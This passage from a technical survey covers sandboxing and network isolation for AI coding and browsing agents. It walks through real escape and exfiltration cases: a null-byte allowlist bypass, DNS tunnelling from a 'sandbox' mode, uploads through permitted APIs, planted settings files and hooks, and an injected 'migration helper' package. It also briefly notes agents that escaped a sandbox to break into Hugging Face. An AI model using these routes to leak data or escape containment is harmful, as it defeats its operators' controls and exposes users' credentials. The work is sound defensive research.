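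| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SPIDES reduced task completion by about 5 to 11 percentage points for three of the models. Completion did not fall for the other two, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, partly because hiding credentials from the main model avoided some refusals by the provider's safety filters. Model costs roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42. SPIDES also required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

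The attack figures do not predict how often these models would be fooled in practice. In most of the attacks, once hostile text reached the model, the researchers replaced the model's response with the attacker's chosen actions. This tests the defence without any help from the model's training. Attacks succeeded often against SOPGuard partly because many were of kinds it was not built to stop. Of the 56 attacks, 26 stayed within one origin, and half aimed to cause an unauthorised action rather than a leak. SOPGuard was designed for neither kind. The tests also assume that the user always recognises an unsafe request.

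SPIDES depends heavily on the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare adding them to providing accessibility information, which many sites already do. SPIDES treats any unlabelled part of a trusted site as trustworthy and public. If a user trusts a shop that has not labelled its customer reviews, SPIDES treats an instruction in a review as though the shop had written it. Until many sites add labels, a user would have to keep the list of trusted sites short, and SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on those sites.

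## Network filters in agent sandboxes

A misled browser agent can leak data by typing it into another site. A coding agent can leak data more directly, because a shell command can open a connection to an outside server. Developers limit these connections with an egress filter, which restricts the outside addresses the sandbox can contact.

A network filter matters most when the model does what the attacker wants. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a prompt to Claude Code, its coding agent. The prompt included, among ordinary-looking steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic's defences against injected text had nothing unusual to detect.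 Anthropic concludes that only limits on network access and readable files work in this situation.

### How an egress filter works

An egress filter has two parts. The operating system blocks every connection from the sandbox except those to a proxy that runs outside it. The proxy compares each destination with a list of permitted host names. To download a package, for example, a command gives the proxy the host name of the package registry. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its address, connects to it and relays the data. If not, the proxy refuses the connection or prompts the user for a decision.

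According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox applies its network restrictions to each command and to every program the command starts, so a script cannot avoid them by launching another program.

A network filter also depends on file restrictions. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted access to files could escape the sandbox and get network access. Claude Code had a flaw of this kind, which OSV (2026) records as CVE-2026-25725. Until version 2.1.2, code in the sandbox could create a missing settings file containing commands, which Claude Code ran outside the sandbox the next time it started.

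The operating system's part of the filter is simple because it only has to confine the sandbox to one destination. The proxy makes all the finer decisions. It is an ordinary program with full network access, so if it wrongly allows a domain name, the operating system won't block the connection it makes. The attacker's code can also send the proxy any input. Anthropic says that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy Anthropic had written itself.

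### Two flaws in Claude Code's filter

Anthropic made Claude Code's network sandbox generally available on October 20, 2025. For the next five weeks, users who tried to block all outside traffic got no filter. According to Anthropic's advisory on GitHub (2025), sandbox-runtime, the separate library that contains the proxy's code, did not properly enforce the sandbox if the user's policy contained no allowed domains. The code treated an empty list as the absence of a policy.

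Version 0.0.16 of the library fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-66479. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates its severity at only 1.8 out of 10. The score may be low because an attacker must already have code running in the sandbox. But an agent sandbox exists to contain such code, so the score is a poor measure of how much the user lost.

The second flaw came from two pieces of software reading the same host name differently. A user's list could contain a wildcard such as *.google.com, which permits every name with that ending. Security researcher Aonan Guan found that a program in the sandbox could ask the proxy to connect to a host name containing a null byte, a character whose value is zero. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* explains that the filter read the whole name and approved it because the ending matched. The operating system treats a null byte as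 the end of text, so it read only the part before the byte. If that part was the attacker's domain, the proxy connected to the attacker's server.

The address checks that Pydantic AI added to its download tool would not have caught this, because they reject only internal addresses and the attacker's server has a public one. A proxy can prevent the mismatch by rejecting any name with characters not allowed in host names before it checks the list.

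Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing more tightly than reading, so an attacker could have read credentials stored outside the project folder and sent them out. The attacker would still have needed a way to run code in the sandbox, such as a prompt injection. In *Even Claude agrees*, Lyons (2026) reports that Guan told users with a wildcard in their list to treat the whole period as a possible data theft. The advice is sensible for a machine that held valuable keys, though SecurityWeek's report mentions no actual attack.

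### The dispute over disclosure

Guan reported the null-byte flaw on April 3, 2026, and says version 2.1.90 fixed it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had already found the flaw, published the corrected code on March 27 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on March 31. Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate. Users can treat 2.1.90 as the minimum version, since it has the fix by either account.

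Guan accepts Anthropic's timeline but objects that Anthropic issued no advisory or CVE number for the second flaw and left it out of the release notes. The first flaw had an advisory, but it was issued for the library, which many Claude Code users have never heard of. Lyons reports that Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code and that Anthropic refused because the cause was in the library. She also says he found the first flaw, but Anthropic's advisory credits another researcher.

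Anthropic's defence is that anyone could view the corrected code. This is weak, because users would not learn from a code change alone that their filter had failed or that they should replace their keys. Anthropic also had an established way to warn them, since it had published an advisory for the settings-file flaw in Claude Code two months earlier.

Guan argues that a sandbox with a hole is worse than no sandbox, because its users think they have a boundary. That is a fair point about users who gave up another protection in exchange, but it is too strong as a general rule, since the filter with the null-byte flaw could still block ordinary connections to unlisted sites. Anthropic's documentation offers a mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking for approval, and the company says sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84%. In November 2025, someone who used that mode with an empty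 allowlist had no approval prompts for sandboxed commands and no network filter.

### Name lookups from an isolated sandbox

A filter can also fail because it doesn't cover every kind of traffic. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a cloud service for running AI agents, and its Code Interpreter runs code written by an agent. Each session has its own small virtual machine. Customers can choose a public mode with full internet access, a VPC mode that uses a private network they control, or a sandbox mode, which Amazon originally described as "complete isolation with no external access".

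In September 2025, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust found that code running in the "Sandbox" mode of AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter could look up any public host name. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a test in which the sandbox blocked an ordinary connection to the researchers' server but let through the DNS query that preceded it.

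A DNS lookup can carry data out of the sandbox even if no connection follows. The sandbox sends the domain name to a resolver, a server that finds addresses for other programs, and the resolver queries the domain owner's DNS server. If an attacker owns the domain, code in the sandbox can add a piece of private data to the front of the name, and the attacker's server receives it in the query. The server's response can carry instructions back to the sandbox.

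BeyondTrust used repeated lookups to run commands in the sandbox interactively and copy files from the customer's cloud storage. The attack did not break the virtual machine's isolation. An attacker must first get code into the interpreter, which BeyondTrust demonstrated by hiding instructions in a spreadsheet for the agent to analyse.

The damage depends on the cloud permissions the customer has given the interpreter. The default role in Amazon's starter kit could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the account. Unit 42, which reported the same problem to Amazon in November 2025, adds that customers often give a sandboxed interpreter powerful permissions because they believe nothing can leave it.

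Amazon reproduced BeyondTrust's finding within days and deployed a fix on November 1, but had withdrawn it by November 17. In December, it decided instead to change the documentation, which now reads "limited external network access". Amazon said publicly that the service was working as expected, since the sandbox needs DNS to reach S3, Amazon's storage service. It recommends VPC mode for complete isolation, but that mode alone does not close the DNS route, and Unit 42 points customers to a separate DNS firewall.

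Amazon's explanation accounts for only some of the lookups. A sandbox that uses only S3 needs the addresses of S3 servers, so a resolver could refuse every other name. Amazon closed the route in mid-April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. BeyondTrust does not report that sandbox mode lost its access to S3. If sandbox mode kept that access, the service never needed to look up arbitrary names.

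### What a permitted service can do

A filter that reads every name correctly can still let data out through an allowed destination. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Its proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which the product needs. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's workspace containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's API.

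Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning it permits everything the service can do, including storing files for people other than the user. The company added a second proxy that passes a request to its API only if the request carries the virtual machine's own session token. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to bypass the proxy.

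NemoClaw's filter had a similar weakness. *Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) reports two tests for the security company Lasso. In the first, the user asked the agent to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a GitHub repository an attacker had prepared. The agent ran the repository's installation script, which opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project) on the attacker's repository. The pull request contained the agent's credentials file. NemoClaw's policy allowed both GitHub and the programs the script used to contact it.

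In the second test, a malicious npm package checked which routes were open and regularly sent recent shell commands to a Discord server. It also changed the agent's standing instructions. Neither attack broke a rule. Pearl had to make four changes to the early version of NemoClaw before testing, including installing GitHub's command-line tool and letting a program contact Discord. She says later versions have resolved three of the four, so the set-up was not far from ordinary use.

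NVIDIA replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its disclosure program because NemoClaw uses its sandbox to limit the impact of such attacks. Pearl disagrees and argues that a sandbox also needs a way to judge an agent's intent. Lasso sells protection for AI interactions, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The tests show that NemoClaw failed to protect credentials inside the sandbox, but they don't show any failure to protect the rest of the computer. A more dependable remedy is to keep credentials outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* says that NemoClaw now does this with its model-provider keys.

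These attacks used permitted services as the services' operators intended. An attacker can also exploit a vulnerability in a permitted service to take it over and use its network access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) gives the example of a package proxy, a server that downloads software for machines with no direct internet access. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had left their sandbox through a permitted service.

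GitLab recommends treating any service that untrusted code can contact as though it faced the open internet. A sandbox that only downloads packages doesn't need the package proxy's administrative functions, so an operator can block them. The operator can also allow the proxy to connect only to the registries it serves, and watch for long connections or large outgoing transfers, which are rare in normal package traffic. Restricting the proxy's connections seems the most valuable of these measures because it limits an attacker who exploits a previously unknown flaw.

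### Whether a useful agent can do without a network

People usually object to strict filters because an agent needs a network to do its work. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Locked Down" preset for Docker's sandboxes that blocks even the model provider's API, so an agent cannot work until its user permits some connections. The "Balanced" preset permits model providers, package managers and code hosts, which are the kinds of services that were used to send data out of Cowork and NemoClaw.

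One developer who maintains a sandbox for Claude Code accepted the objection at first. *Leave network egress open; egress filtering is out of scope* (2026), a design decision recorded in May, cites the agent's need to reach Anthropic's API and code hosts, though reaching those services does not require access to all others. Five weeks later, the project began restricting the agent's network by default, with an option to turn the restriction off.

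The network access a sandbox needs also depends partly on where the harness runs. If the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, the agent's shell commands don't need access to the model provider. They may still need packages and source code, but a filter can permit only particular uses of the services that provide them. NVIDIA's documentation describes rules that limit access to a destination by program, HTTP method and path. For example, its rule for Python's package index allows downloads but not publishing.

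The table applies four restrictions to the attacks described above. It assumes that the filter enforces each restriction correctly.

| Restriction | AgentCore lookups | Cowork upload | NemoClaw pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proxy looks up names, after checking its list | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Downloads only | allowed | blocked, along with requests to the model | blocked, along with the user's own changes |
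| Only the paths the task needs | allowed | blocked if the task needs no uploads | blocked if limited to the user's repositories |
| Only the user's own credential | allowed | blocked | allowed if that credential works on the attacker's repository |

Blocking DNS inside the sandbox removes little functionality, because programs that support a proxy can give it a host name without looking up the address themselves. The proxy must check the name before looking it up, because a DNS query for a name that isn't on the allowlist could itself contain stolen data.

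A download-only rule suits package registries, but it does not make the packages safe. NVIDIA warns that they may contain malicious code, which runs with whatever other access the sandbox has. A download request can also carry data out of the sandbox in its URL. With a read-only mirror, that data would normally reach only the mirror's operator. The mirror should not fetch arbitrary URLs for its clients, because that could pass the data on to others.

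A hostile script can get around per-program network limits by starting a permitted program, as Lasso's script did with GitHub's tools. NVIDIA identifies each program by its location and a fingerprint of its contents, which stops an attacker from substituting another program but not from running the permitted one.

Most traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that limits requests by method and path has to decrypt them first. This makes the proxy more complicated and means it handles more of the user's secrets. It also breaks some software. NemoClaw's npm preset checks only the host, port and program, because the way recent versions of Node.js connect through a proxy is incompatible with the closer inspection. The network filter therefore would not block an agent from publishing a package to npm, although it would block the same action on Python's package index.

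Many filters ask the user whether to allow destinations the policy doesn't cover, and the user's approvals can undo a narrow policy. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. In NemoClaw, approving a new destination permits it until the user deletes and recreates the sandbox, and NVIDIA warns that this is risky for a site that hosts content from many people. NemoClaw also has a "Personal" setting that lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any address on the two standard web ports. This setting avoids most prompts, but it no longer protects against an agent sending private files to a stranger. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted prompts and data, which excludes agents that read unfamiliar web pages.

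## Design principles for isolating an agent's execution environment

A network filter controls only one route out of a sandbox, so the operating system or a virtual machine has to block the others. Developers can do this in several ways, and their choice affects how hard it is to break out. The choice matters less for attacks like those on OpenClaw and DeepSeek Harness, which succeeded because a program outside the sandbox accepted commands it should have refused. A safe design therefore also has to secure the services, credentials and files around the sandbox.

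### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls files, memory and devices for every program. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) groups agent sandboxes mainly by whether the code inside uses the host's kernel or has its own.

An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's command as an ordinary process on the host, and the kernel blocks whatever the sandbox's rules forbid. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, Landlock restricts files and network ports, seccomp blocks selected system calls, and bubblewrap gives the process its own namespaces. These sandboxes start quickly. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that combines Landlock and seccomp. In the paper's tests, the tool added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command. Docker took roughly a quarter of a second to run the same command, about 44 times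 as long as Sandlock. The tests were run on one workstation and did not include Seatbelt or bubblewrap.

This approach lets hostile code make requests directly to the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can expose the whole machine. Wang and Zheng exclude such bugs from Sandlock's threat model and recommend a small virtual machine for code from mutually hostile customers.

A container has the same weakness on Linux, although it also gives the code its own file system. On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so an attacker who escapes from a container reaches that virtual machine before the Mac itself. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of containers with weaknesses such as misconfigurations and kernel flaws, and reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now saturates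 it. A container with a known weakness is no longer much of an obstacle to this model, although the result does not show that it can escape from every container.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so the attacker's code has less direct contact with the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes an architecture for healthcare agents, gives the cost as 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new TCP connection and 20% to 40% on sequential file reads. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so most users would not notice the difference. A developer who compiles a large project might.

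A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware. To escape, an attacker needs a bug in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the few devices it emulates. Firecracker, the program Amazon uses to run customers' code, boots a microVM in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026).

| Kind of isolation | Shared with the host | What a flaw can expose | Published cost |
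|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | the kernel | the host, through a kernel bug or a missing rule | about 5 ms per command for Landlock with seccomp |
| Container | the kernel | the host, through a bug in the kernel or the container software | about 250 ms per command |
| gVisor | the kernel, behind a second one | first gVisor's own process, then the host through a further bug | 2–5 ms per connection; file reads 20–40% slower |
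| Small virtual machine | the hypervisor and virtual devices | the host, through a bug in either | boots in the low hundreds of ms |

Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but does not rank them against Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the attacks a developer expects. In his informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited mostly through his own networks, so the figure is only a rough indication. Ease of use also affects security, because people who turn off an awkward sandbox are less protected than those who leave a weaker one on.

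### Keep the policy where the agent cannot change it

The program that enforces the sandbox's rules, and the settings it reads, should be where the agent's code cannot modify or control them, because an attacker who can edit the rules can escape without exploiting a kernel bug.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) takes this principle unusually far by running the agent and its tools in one virtual machine and keeping the policy, credentials and logs in another. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own and must request every file and connection from the second machine, so an attacker who takes over the agent machine's kernel still cannot change the policy. Airlock also uses a processor feature that prevents the host's operating system from reading either machine's memory.

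In tests on 12 agent tasks, each repeated six times, Airlock increased the average completion time by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local processing took 33% longer, but the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. Network throughput between the two machines was 51% to 70% lower than between two programs in one machine, which would matter more for large downloads. These figures are provisional because the tests used a development board to approximate the overhead on processors with this feature.

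A developer who trusts the host can get most of the benefit from one ordinary virtual machine, with the harness outside it. When a task turns out to need another folder or website, the user can still change the fixed rules, provided that the request for approval appears outside the sandbox. In Tracekit Box, an open-source sandbox from Ghosh's company, a connection to an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for someone on the host to approve it.

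### Make local services check their callers

MCP Inspector and Cline accepted commands because they arrived over loopback. Requiring a random token that neither a web page nor the sandbox can read fixes this with little extra work for the developer. Checking the Host and Origin headers adds protection against web pages if the token leaks.

Services that the harness's developer did not write are harder to protect. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven ways around the sandboxes of popular coding tools. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that agents in three of these tools (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor) could reach Docker's local service despite their other restrictions. Docker's service can start a container with access to the host's files, so the agent could use Docker to do what its own sandbox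 prohibited.

Cohen and colleagues point out that developers' computers also run databases, build services and language servers, any of which might act for the agent in this way. Nobody can add a login to all of them. The sandbox should instead block all access to the host's loopback except for the services the task needs.

Authentication also does not help if an authorised caller has too much power. An agent with a valid reason to use Docker could still request a container that exposes the user's documents. The harness can offer a narrower service, such as one that runs the project's tests in a new container with fixed settings. This takes more work than sharing Docker's socket, and the agent loses some flexibility.

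### Separate the browser, the shell and the credentials

AutoJack needed the agent's browser to share a loopback network with a program that could start other programs. Running the browser and that program in separate environments removes the connection. Separation also helps break up what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders.

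Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can split a task into stages, each with its own permissions, and connect them with one-way pipes. In their example, the first stage reads a private file and passes the contents to a second stage that cannot open the file. An attacker who controls the second stage gets only what the first one sends. The developer has to plan these stages, and some steps cannot be divided because they need private data, outside text and a network at the same time.

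Even when the browser and the shell run in separate environments, an injected instruction can pass from one to the other through the model's conversation, because the model reads a web page and then writes a shell command. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested put the results of different tools into one shared context. They recommend giving each tool call only the data it needs and labelling where that data came from.

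Isolating the browser from the shell and the keys is still worthwhile, because otherwise an exploit in the browser may give an attacker both immediately. When they are in separate environments, the attacker has to get the model to issue a command, and the harness can check that command before running it.

### Deny access unless the policy grants it

Pillar also found a flaw in the sandbox of Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The sandbox's Seatbelt profile allowed everything by default and listed the exceptions. Cohen and colleagues used operating-system features missing from the list to run code outside the sandbox.

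Developers are more likely to notice a mistake in a deny-by-default profile than in an allow-by-default one. If they forget to grant a permission, a tool breaks and someone reports it. Forgetting a prohibition in an allow-by-default profile breaks nothing, so they may not notice the gap before an attacker does.

The same reasoning applies when a protection is unavailable. Sandlock refuses to start if the kernel lacks a feature it needs. Claude Code's network filter instead failed open, treating an empty list of allowed sites as permission to contact any site.

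A grant also has to specify more than a command's name. Codex ran `git show` without approval because the command normally only displays information, but Cohen and colleagues found arguments that made it do more and used them to run code. Checking the arguments would help, but Wang and Zheng treat such checks only as a warning signal, because hostile code can rename a program or do the same work without it. File and network rules in the kernel apply regardless of the program's name.

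Strict defaults take time to set up. Python, Node and two other common tools ran unmodified in Sandlock once Wang and Zheng had granted them access to temporary folders, but nobody has tested a wide range of software this way. The main risk is that users whose tools keep breaking will grant every permission. Ready-made policies for common jobs, which Tracekit Box includes, reduce that risk more than further prompts would.

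### Keep credentials short-lived or outside the sandbox

Gemini CLI's container included the folder where the tool keeps the user's Google login token. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, a study by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber for the security company Cymulate, notes that code in the container could read the token and send it to an attacker without escaping the container. The attacker could then use the victim's Google account from another computer until the victim revoked the token.

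Ghosh's Tracekit Box gives the agent a placeholder instead of a key. When the agent sends a request to the host the key is meant for, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key, in one specified header. The proxy blocks the placeholder or the key anywhere else in the traffic it can read, and removes the key from replies in case the service repeats it. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to hosts that need a key, so programs in the sandbox must trust its certificate. Tracekit Box also leaves credential files, such as SSH keys, out of the copy of the project that the agent receives.

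Some tools cannot work with a placeholder, for example because they use a key to compute a signature. The harness can give such a tool a credential that expires soon after the task and works only on the relevant project. The narrow scope probably matters more than the expiry time, because a script can copy or delete a lot in ten minutes.

With either arrangement, the agent can still misuse the service while it has access, but the attacker can't keep that access afterwards or use it for something unrelated to the task.

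### Discard the environment after each task

A malicious package from one task should not remain for the next. Tracekit Box starts each job in a new virtual machine and keeps changes to the system's files in memory, so the changes disappear when the machine stops.

New environments take time to prepare, mostly because they must load software libraries and data. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that starts sandboxes from saved copies of memory in which common libraries are already loaded. In tests with 15,000 scripts, this reduced start-up time and total time. These copies must be made before the sandbox reads anything untrusted, or every task later started from them will include any changes an attacker made.

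Users also want an agent to keep their preferences and installed tools between sessions. The harness can save selected items, but an attack can survive in any of them. Pirch and colleagues used an add-on to overwrite the memory files of OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and the changes would influence what those agents did in later sessions.

Deleting a sandbox does not undo its effects outside it. For example, the altered model template in the NemoClaw attack would have remained on the host. Sandlock can hold back an agent's file changes and discard them if the user rejects the result, but it cannot recall data that the agent has already sent over the network.

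### Treat files from the sandbox as untrusted

A coding agent has to pass some files out of its sandbox, because its job is to change the project. In almost all of Pillar's seven findings, the agent wrote something in the project folder, where it was allowed to write, rather than breaking the sandbox directly. A trusted program outside the sandbox later ran what the agent wrote or treated it as safe. Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four patterns.

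| Product | How code got past the sandbox | Pattern | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Seatbelt rules left system features open | Incomplete list of prohibitions | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Agent used Docker's local service | Powerful service outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Codex CLI | A Git command on the safe list had other effects | Command trusted by name | Fixed, with a bounty |
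| Cursor | Editor ran a Python interpreter that the agent had changed | Project settings that run code | Fixed |
| Cursor | Editor read Git settings from a disguised folder | Project settings that run code | Fixed |
| Cursor | Agent wrote a hook, a command that runs on certain events | Project settings that run code | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Host ran an editor task that the agent had written | Project settings that run code | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |

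The Python case shows how ordinary these routes are, since neither the agent nor Cursor's Python extension did anything unusual for a development tool. Many projects contain their own copy of the Python interpreter. When the extension examines a project, it looks for such copies and runs them to get information about them. The agent replaced the interpreter from inside the sandbox, and the extension ran the replacement outside it.

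Kalendarov and colleagues found a similar weakness in the settings of three command-line agents. In Claude Code, it was the flaw that let sandboxed code create a missing settings file and plant commands in it. The sandbox blocked writes to the file only if it already existed, and by default it did not. In Gemini CLI, the container could write to the user's main settings folder, so a command planted there would run no matter which project the user opened next. Codex let the agent create a missing settings folder without approval. A setting there can name a command to run after each of the agent's turns, for example to show a notification, and Codex ran that command outside the sandbox.

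The vendors disagreed about whether these were flaws. Anthropic fixed the issue in its product within 16 days of the report and paid a bounty. Google had not announced a decision after 90 days, when Cymulate published its findings on April 7, 2026. OpenAI closed the report as "informational", replying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings file required approval. The researchers answered that prompt injection was only the delivery method, and that their video showed the file appearing without an approval prompt when the folder was missing.

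The researchers have the better argument about scope. A sandbox exists to contain an agent that does something harmful, so a vendor cannot reasonably dismiss an escape just because the agent first had to be misled. A vendor can fairly consider how hard it is to mislead the agent when rating severity, as Google did with Pillar's Antigravity findings. Google accepted them as valid but downgraded them because an attacker would need social engineering or a repository that the user trusted. OpenAI's position also seems inconsistent, since it paid a bounty for Pillar's Git finding, which an attacker would probably exploit through injected text too.

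Written instructions can have a similar effect without running any code. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents, withholding the agents' names during disclosure. All eight added rule files from the project folder to the model's prompt, seven without telling the user. An agent that edits such a file can therefore change the instructions for its next session. By combining several weaknesses, the researchers ran commands of their choice through five of the agents, and in four they could steal data from anywhere on the machine, all without needing the user's approval.

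Tracekit Box never lets the agent write to the real project. The agent works on a copy, and the host receives a patch listing the changes. Tracekit Box checks each file in the patch before writing anything, and requires explicit consent for sensitive files. For harnesses that share the real folder with the agent, Kalendarov and colleagues recommend making all settings paths read-only, including those that do not exist yet. Cohen and colleagues suggest that editors run their helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, which would have confined the replaced Python interpreter.

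When an agent delivers its changes as a patch, users can't watch it edit files in their own editor, and they have more to review. Many will skim a large patch, and even careful reviewers can miss a backdoor in ordinary source code. The backdoor then runs when they test the project, so developers should run the tests in a sandbox as well.

Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that an agent was "never sandboxed" if it can write the future inputs of other systems. A sandbox still stops an agent from doing much immediate harm, such as reading private keys. Pillar also sells software that monitors how other programs use an agent's files, so it benefits from the view that sandboxes are not enough. Still, its findings show that the folder shared with the host needs as much care as the network.

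### One hostile page in a well-separated layout

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade a library in a private project. The agent has to read the library's documentation on the web, install the new version, change the code and run the tests. The following layout adds a separate browser to the design of Tracekit Box.

The harness runs on the developer's computer and holds the policy, the log and the keys. The developer gives it tasks through a desktop application connected by a Unix socket, which web pages cannot open. The agent's shell runs in a small virtual machine with a copy of the project and no credentials. The agent's browser runs in a second virtual machine, with the browser's own sandbox on and none of the developer's cookies. Neither virtual machine can connect directly to the network or look up host names. A separate proxy on the host makes the outside connections for each.

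| From | To | What the connection permits |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop application | Harness | Tasks, approvals and changes to the policy |
| Harness | Model provider | Prompts, with the key added on the host |
| Harness | Shell machine | Commands in; output and the final patch back |
| Harness | Browser machine | Page addresses and clicks in; page text back |
| Browser machine | Web proxy | Visits to public addresses only |
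| Shell machine | Package proxy | Downloads from one package registry |

Everything else is blocked, including connections between the two virtual machines and from either machine to the rest of the host.

The agent searches for an upgrade guide and opens a page an attacker has prepared. A script on the page tries common ports on loopback. It finds nothing because localhost now refers to the browser machine, and the harness controls the browser through a pipe instead of a network port. The attacker then tries DNS rebinding, which also fails because the web proxy connects only to public addresses it has checked.

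If the page exploits an unpatched bug and takes over the browser machine, the attacker finds no project files or accounts there. They can still contact public websites from the developer's internet connection and falsify any page the agent reads for the rest of the task.

The page also contains text telling the agent to install a "migration helper". The model follows the instruction, and the package proxy allows the download because the attacker has published the package in the permitted registry. The package's installation script runs in the shell machine, where it can read the private source code but has no access to keys and no connection to the harness. The script could hide data in download requests, but if the package proxy serves a read-only mirror, only the mirror's operator receives them.

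The attacker can still extract source code through the model. The script can print an instruction telling the agent to open a web address that contains part of the code. The model reads this output and passes the address to the browser. The code then leaves through two permitted connections, even though the two machines are not directly connected.

The harness can block this route by opening only addresses supplied by the developer, returned by a search, or copied exactly from a page. An attacker who has not seen the source code cannot prepare a link that contains it. The agent would also need approval to fill in forms. Some information could still leak through the search queries the agent writes. An attacker could also offer many links and learn something from which one the agent opens. These limits would be irritating in research that involves many interactive sites, but an agent reading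 documentation rarely needs to construct an address.

Finally, the package changes the project by adding an editor task that runs a program and by inserting a small backdoor into the source code. The harness marks the editor task as sensitive, and the developer refuses it. The backdoor looks like ordinary code, so the developer may accept it. The patch also adds the "migration helper" to the project's list of dependencies. If the developer accepts that line, their own computer will install the package even though the harness has deleted both virtual machines.

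### Tests of isolated designs

Nobody has published a test of this whole layout, but researchers have tested parts of it. Ghosh reports that Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks. These included checks that the virtual machine had no network interface, that a request to a cloud metadata address was refused, and that a proxy added a key for its intended host but blocked the key when it appeared in another header. Automated tests with malformed input produced nine findings, which he fixed. These are the developer's own tests of an early version, which does not yet use Firecracker's jailer, an extra layer of confinement around the virtual machine program.

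Wang and Zheng ran ten simple checks on Sandlock, such as attempts to read a forbidden file or contact an unlisted host, and all gave the expected result. Abdollahi and colleagues support their claims about Airlock's security mainly by analysing its design, and their experiments on agent tasks measure speed. These evaluations don't show how well the three systems would resist a determined outside attacker.

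Pirch and colleagues tested existing agents from the outside with 16 attacks. Some targeted sandboxes and web fetching, while others tried to read other users' data, tamper with logs or send unauthorised messages. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, and 11 worked against NemoClaw, even though it runs the whole agent in a sandbox. NemoClaw's sandbox protected the host well but did little to separate the users, add-ons and logs inside it. Seven attacks worked against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, but some of the 16 did not apply to those agents because they lack the relevant features.

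### Misuse of permitted access

Two attacks worked against all four agents. In the first, one user told the agent a secret and another user got it by asking. In the second, the attacker got the agent to send a message to a stranger. The agent had legitimate access to both users' conversations and to the messaging account, so neither attack required escaping the sandbox.

Giving each user a new, separate session would prevent the first attack, because the session would not contain anyone else's secrets. A list of permitted recipients would stop the second. But an agent that handles a company's email must be able to write to customers, and it could still send a permitted recipient the wrong file. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from Airlock's guarantees. Ghosh similarly states that Tracekit Box restricts whom the agent may contact but not what it may send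 them.

Reliable records help to find and repair such damage afterwards. Airlock can record each new connection in an outside ledger before the connection opens, which slows tasks by about 4%. An attacker who later takes over the logging machine cannot change those earlier entries without detection. The ledger may show that the agent contacted the company's mail service, but not whether the user wanted the message sent.

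The harness can hold the result of a hard-to-reverse action until the user has seen it. Wang and Zheng propose extending Sandlock to delay outgoing web requests until the user accepts the finished work. This would suit emails and code submissions, which can usually wait an hour. It would not work for a request if the agent needs the reply to continue.
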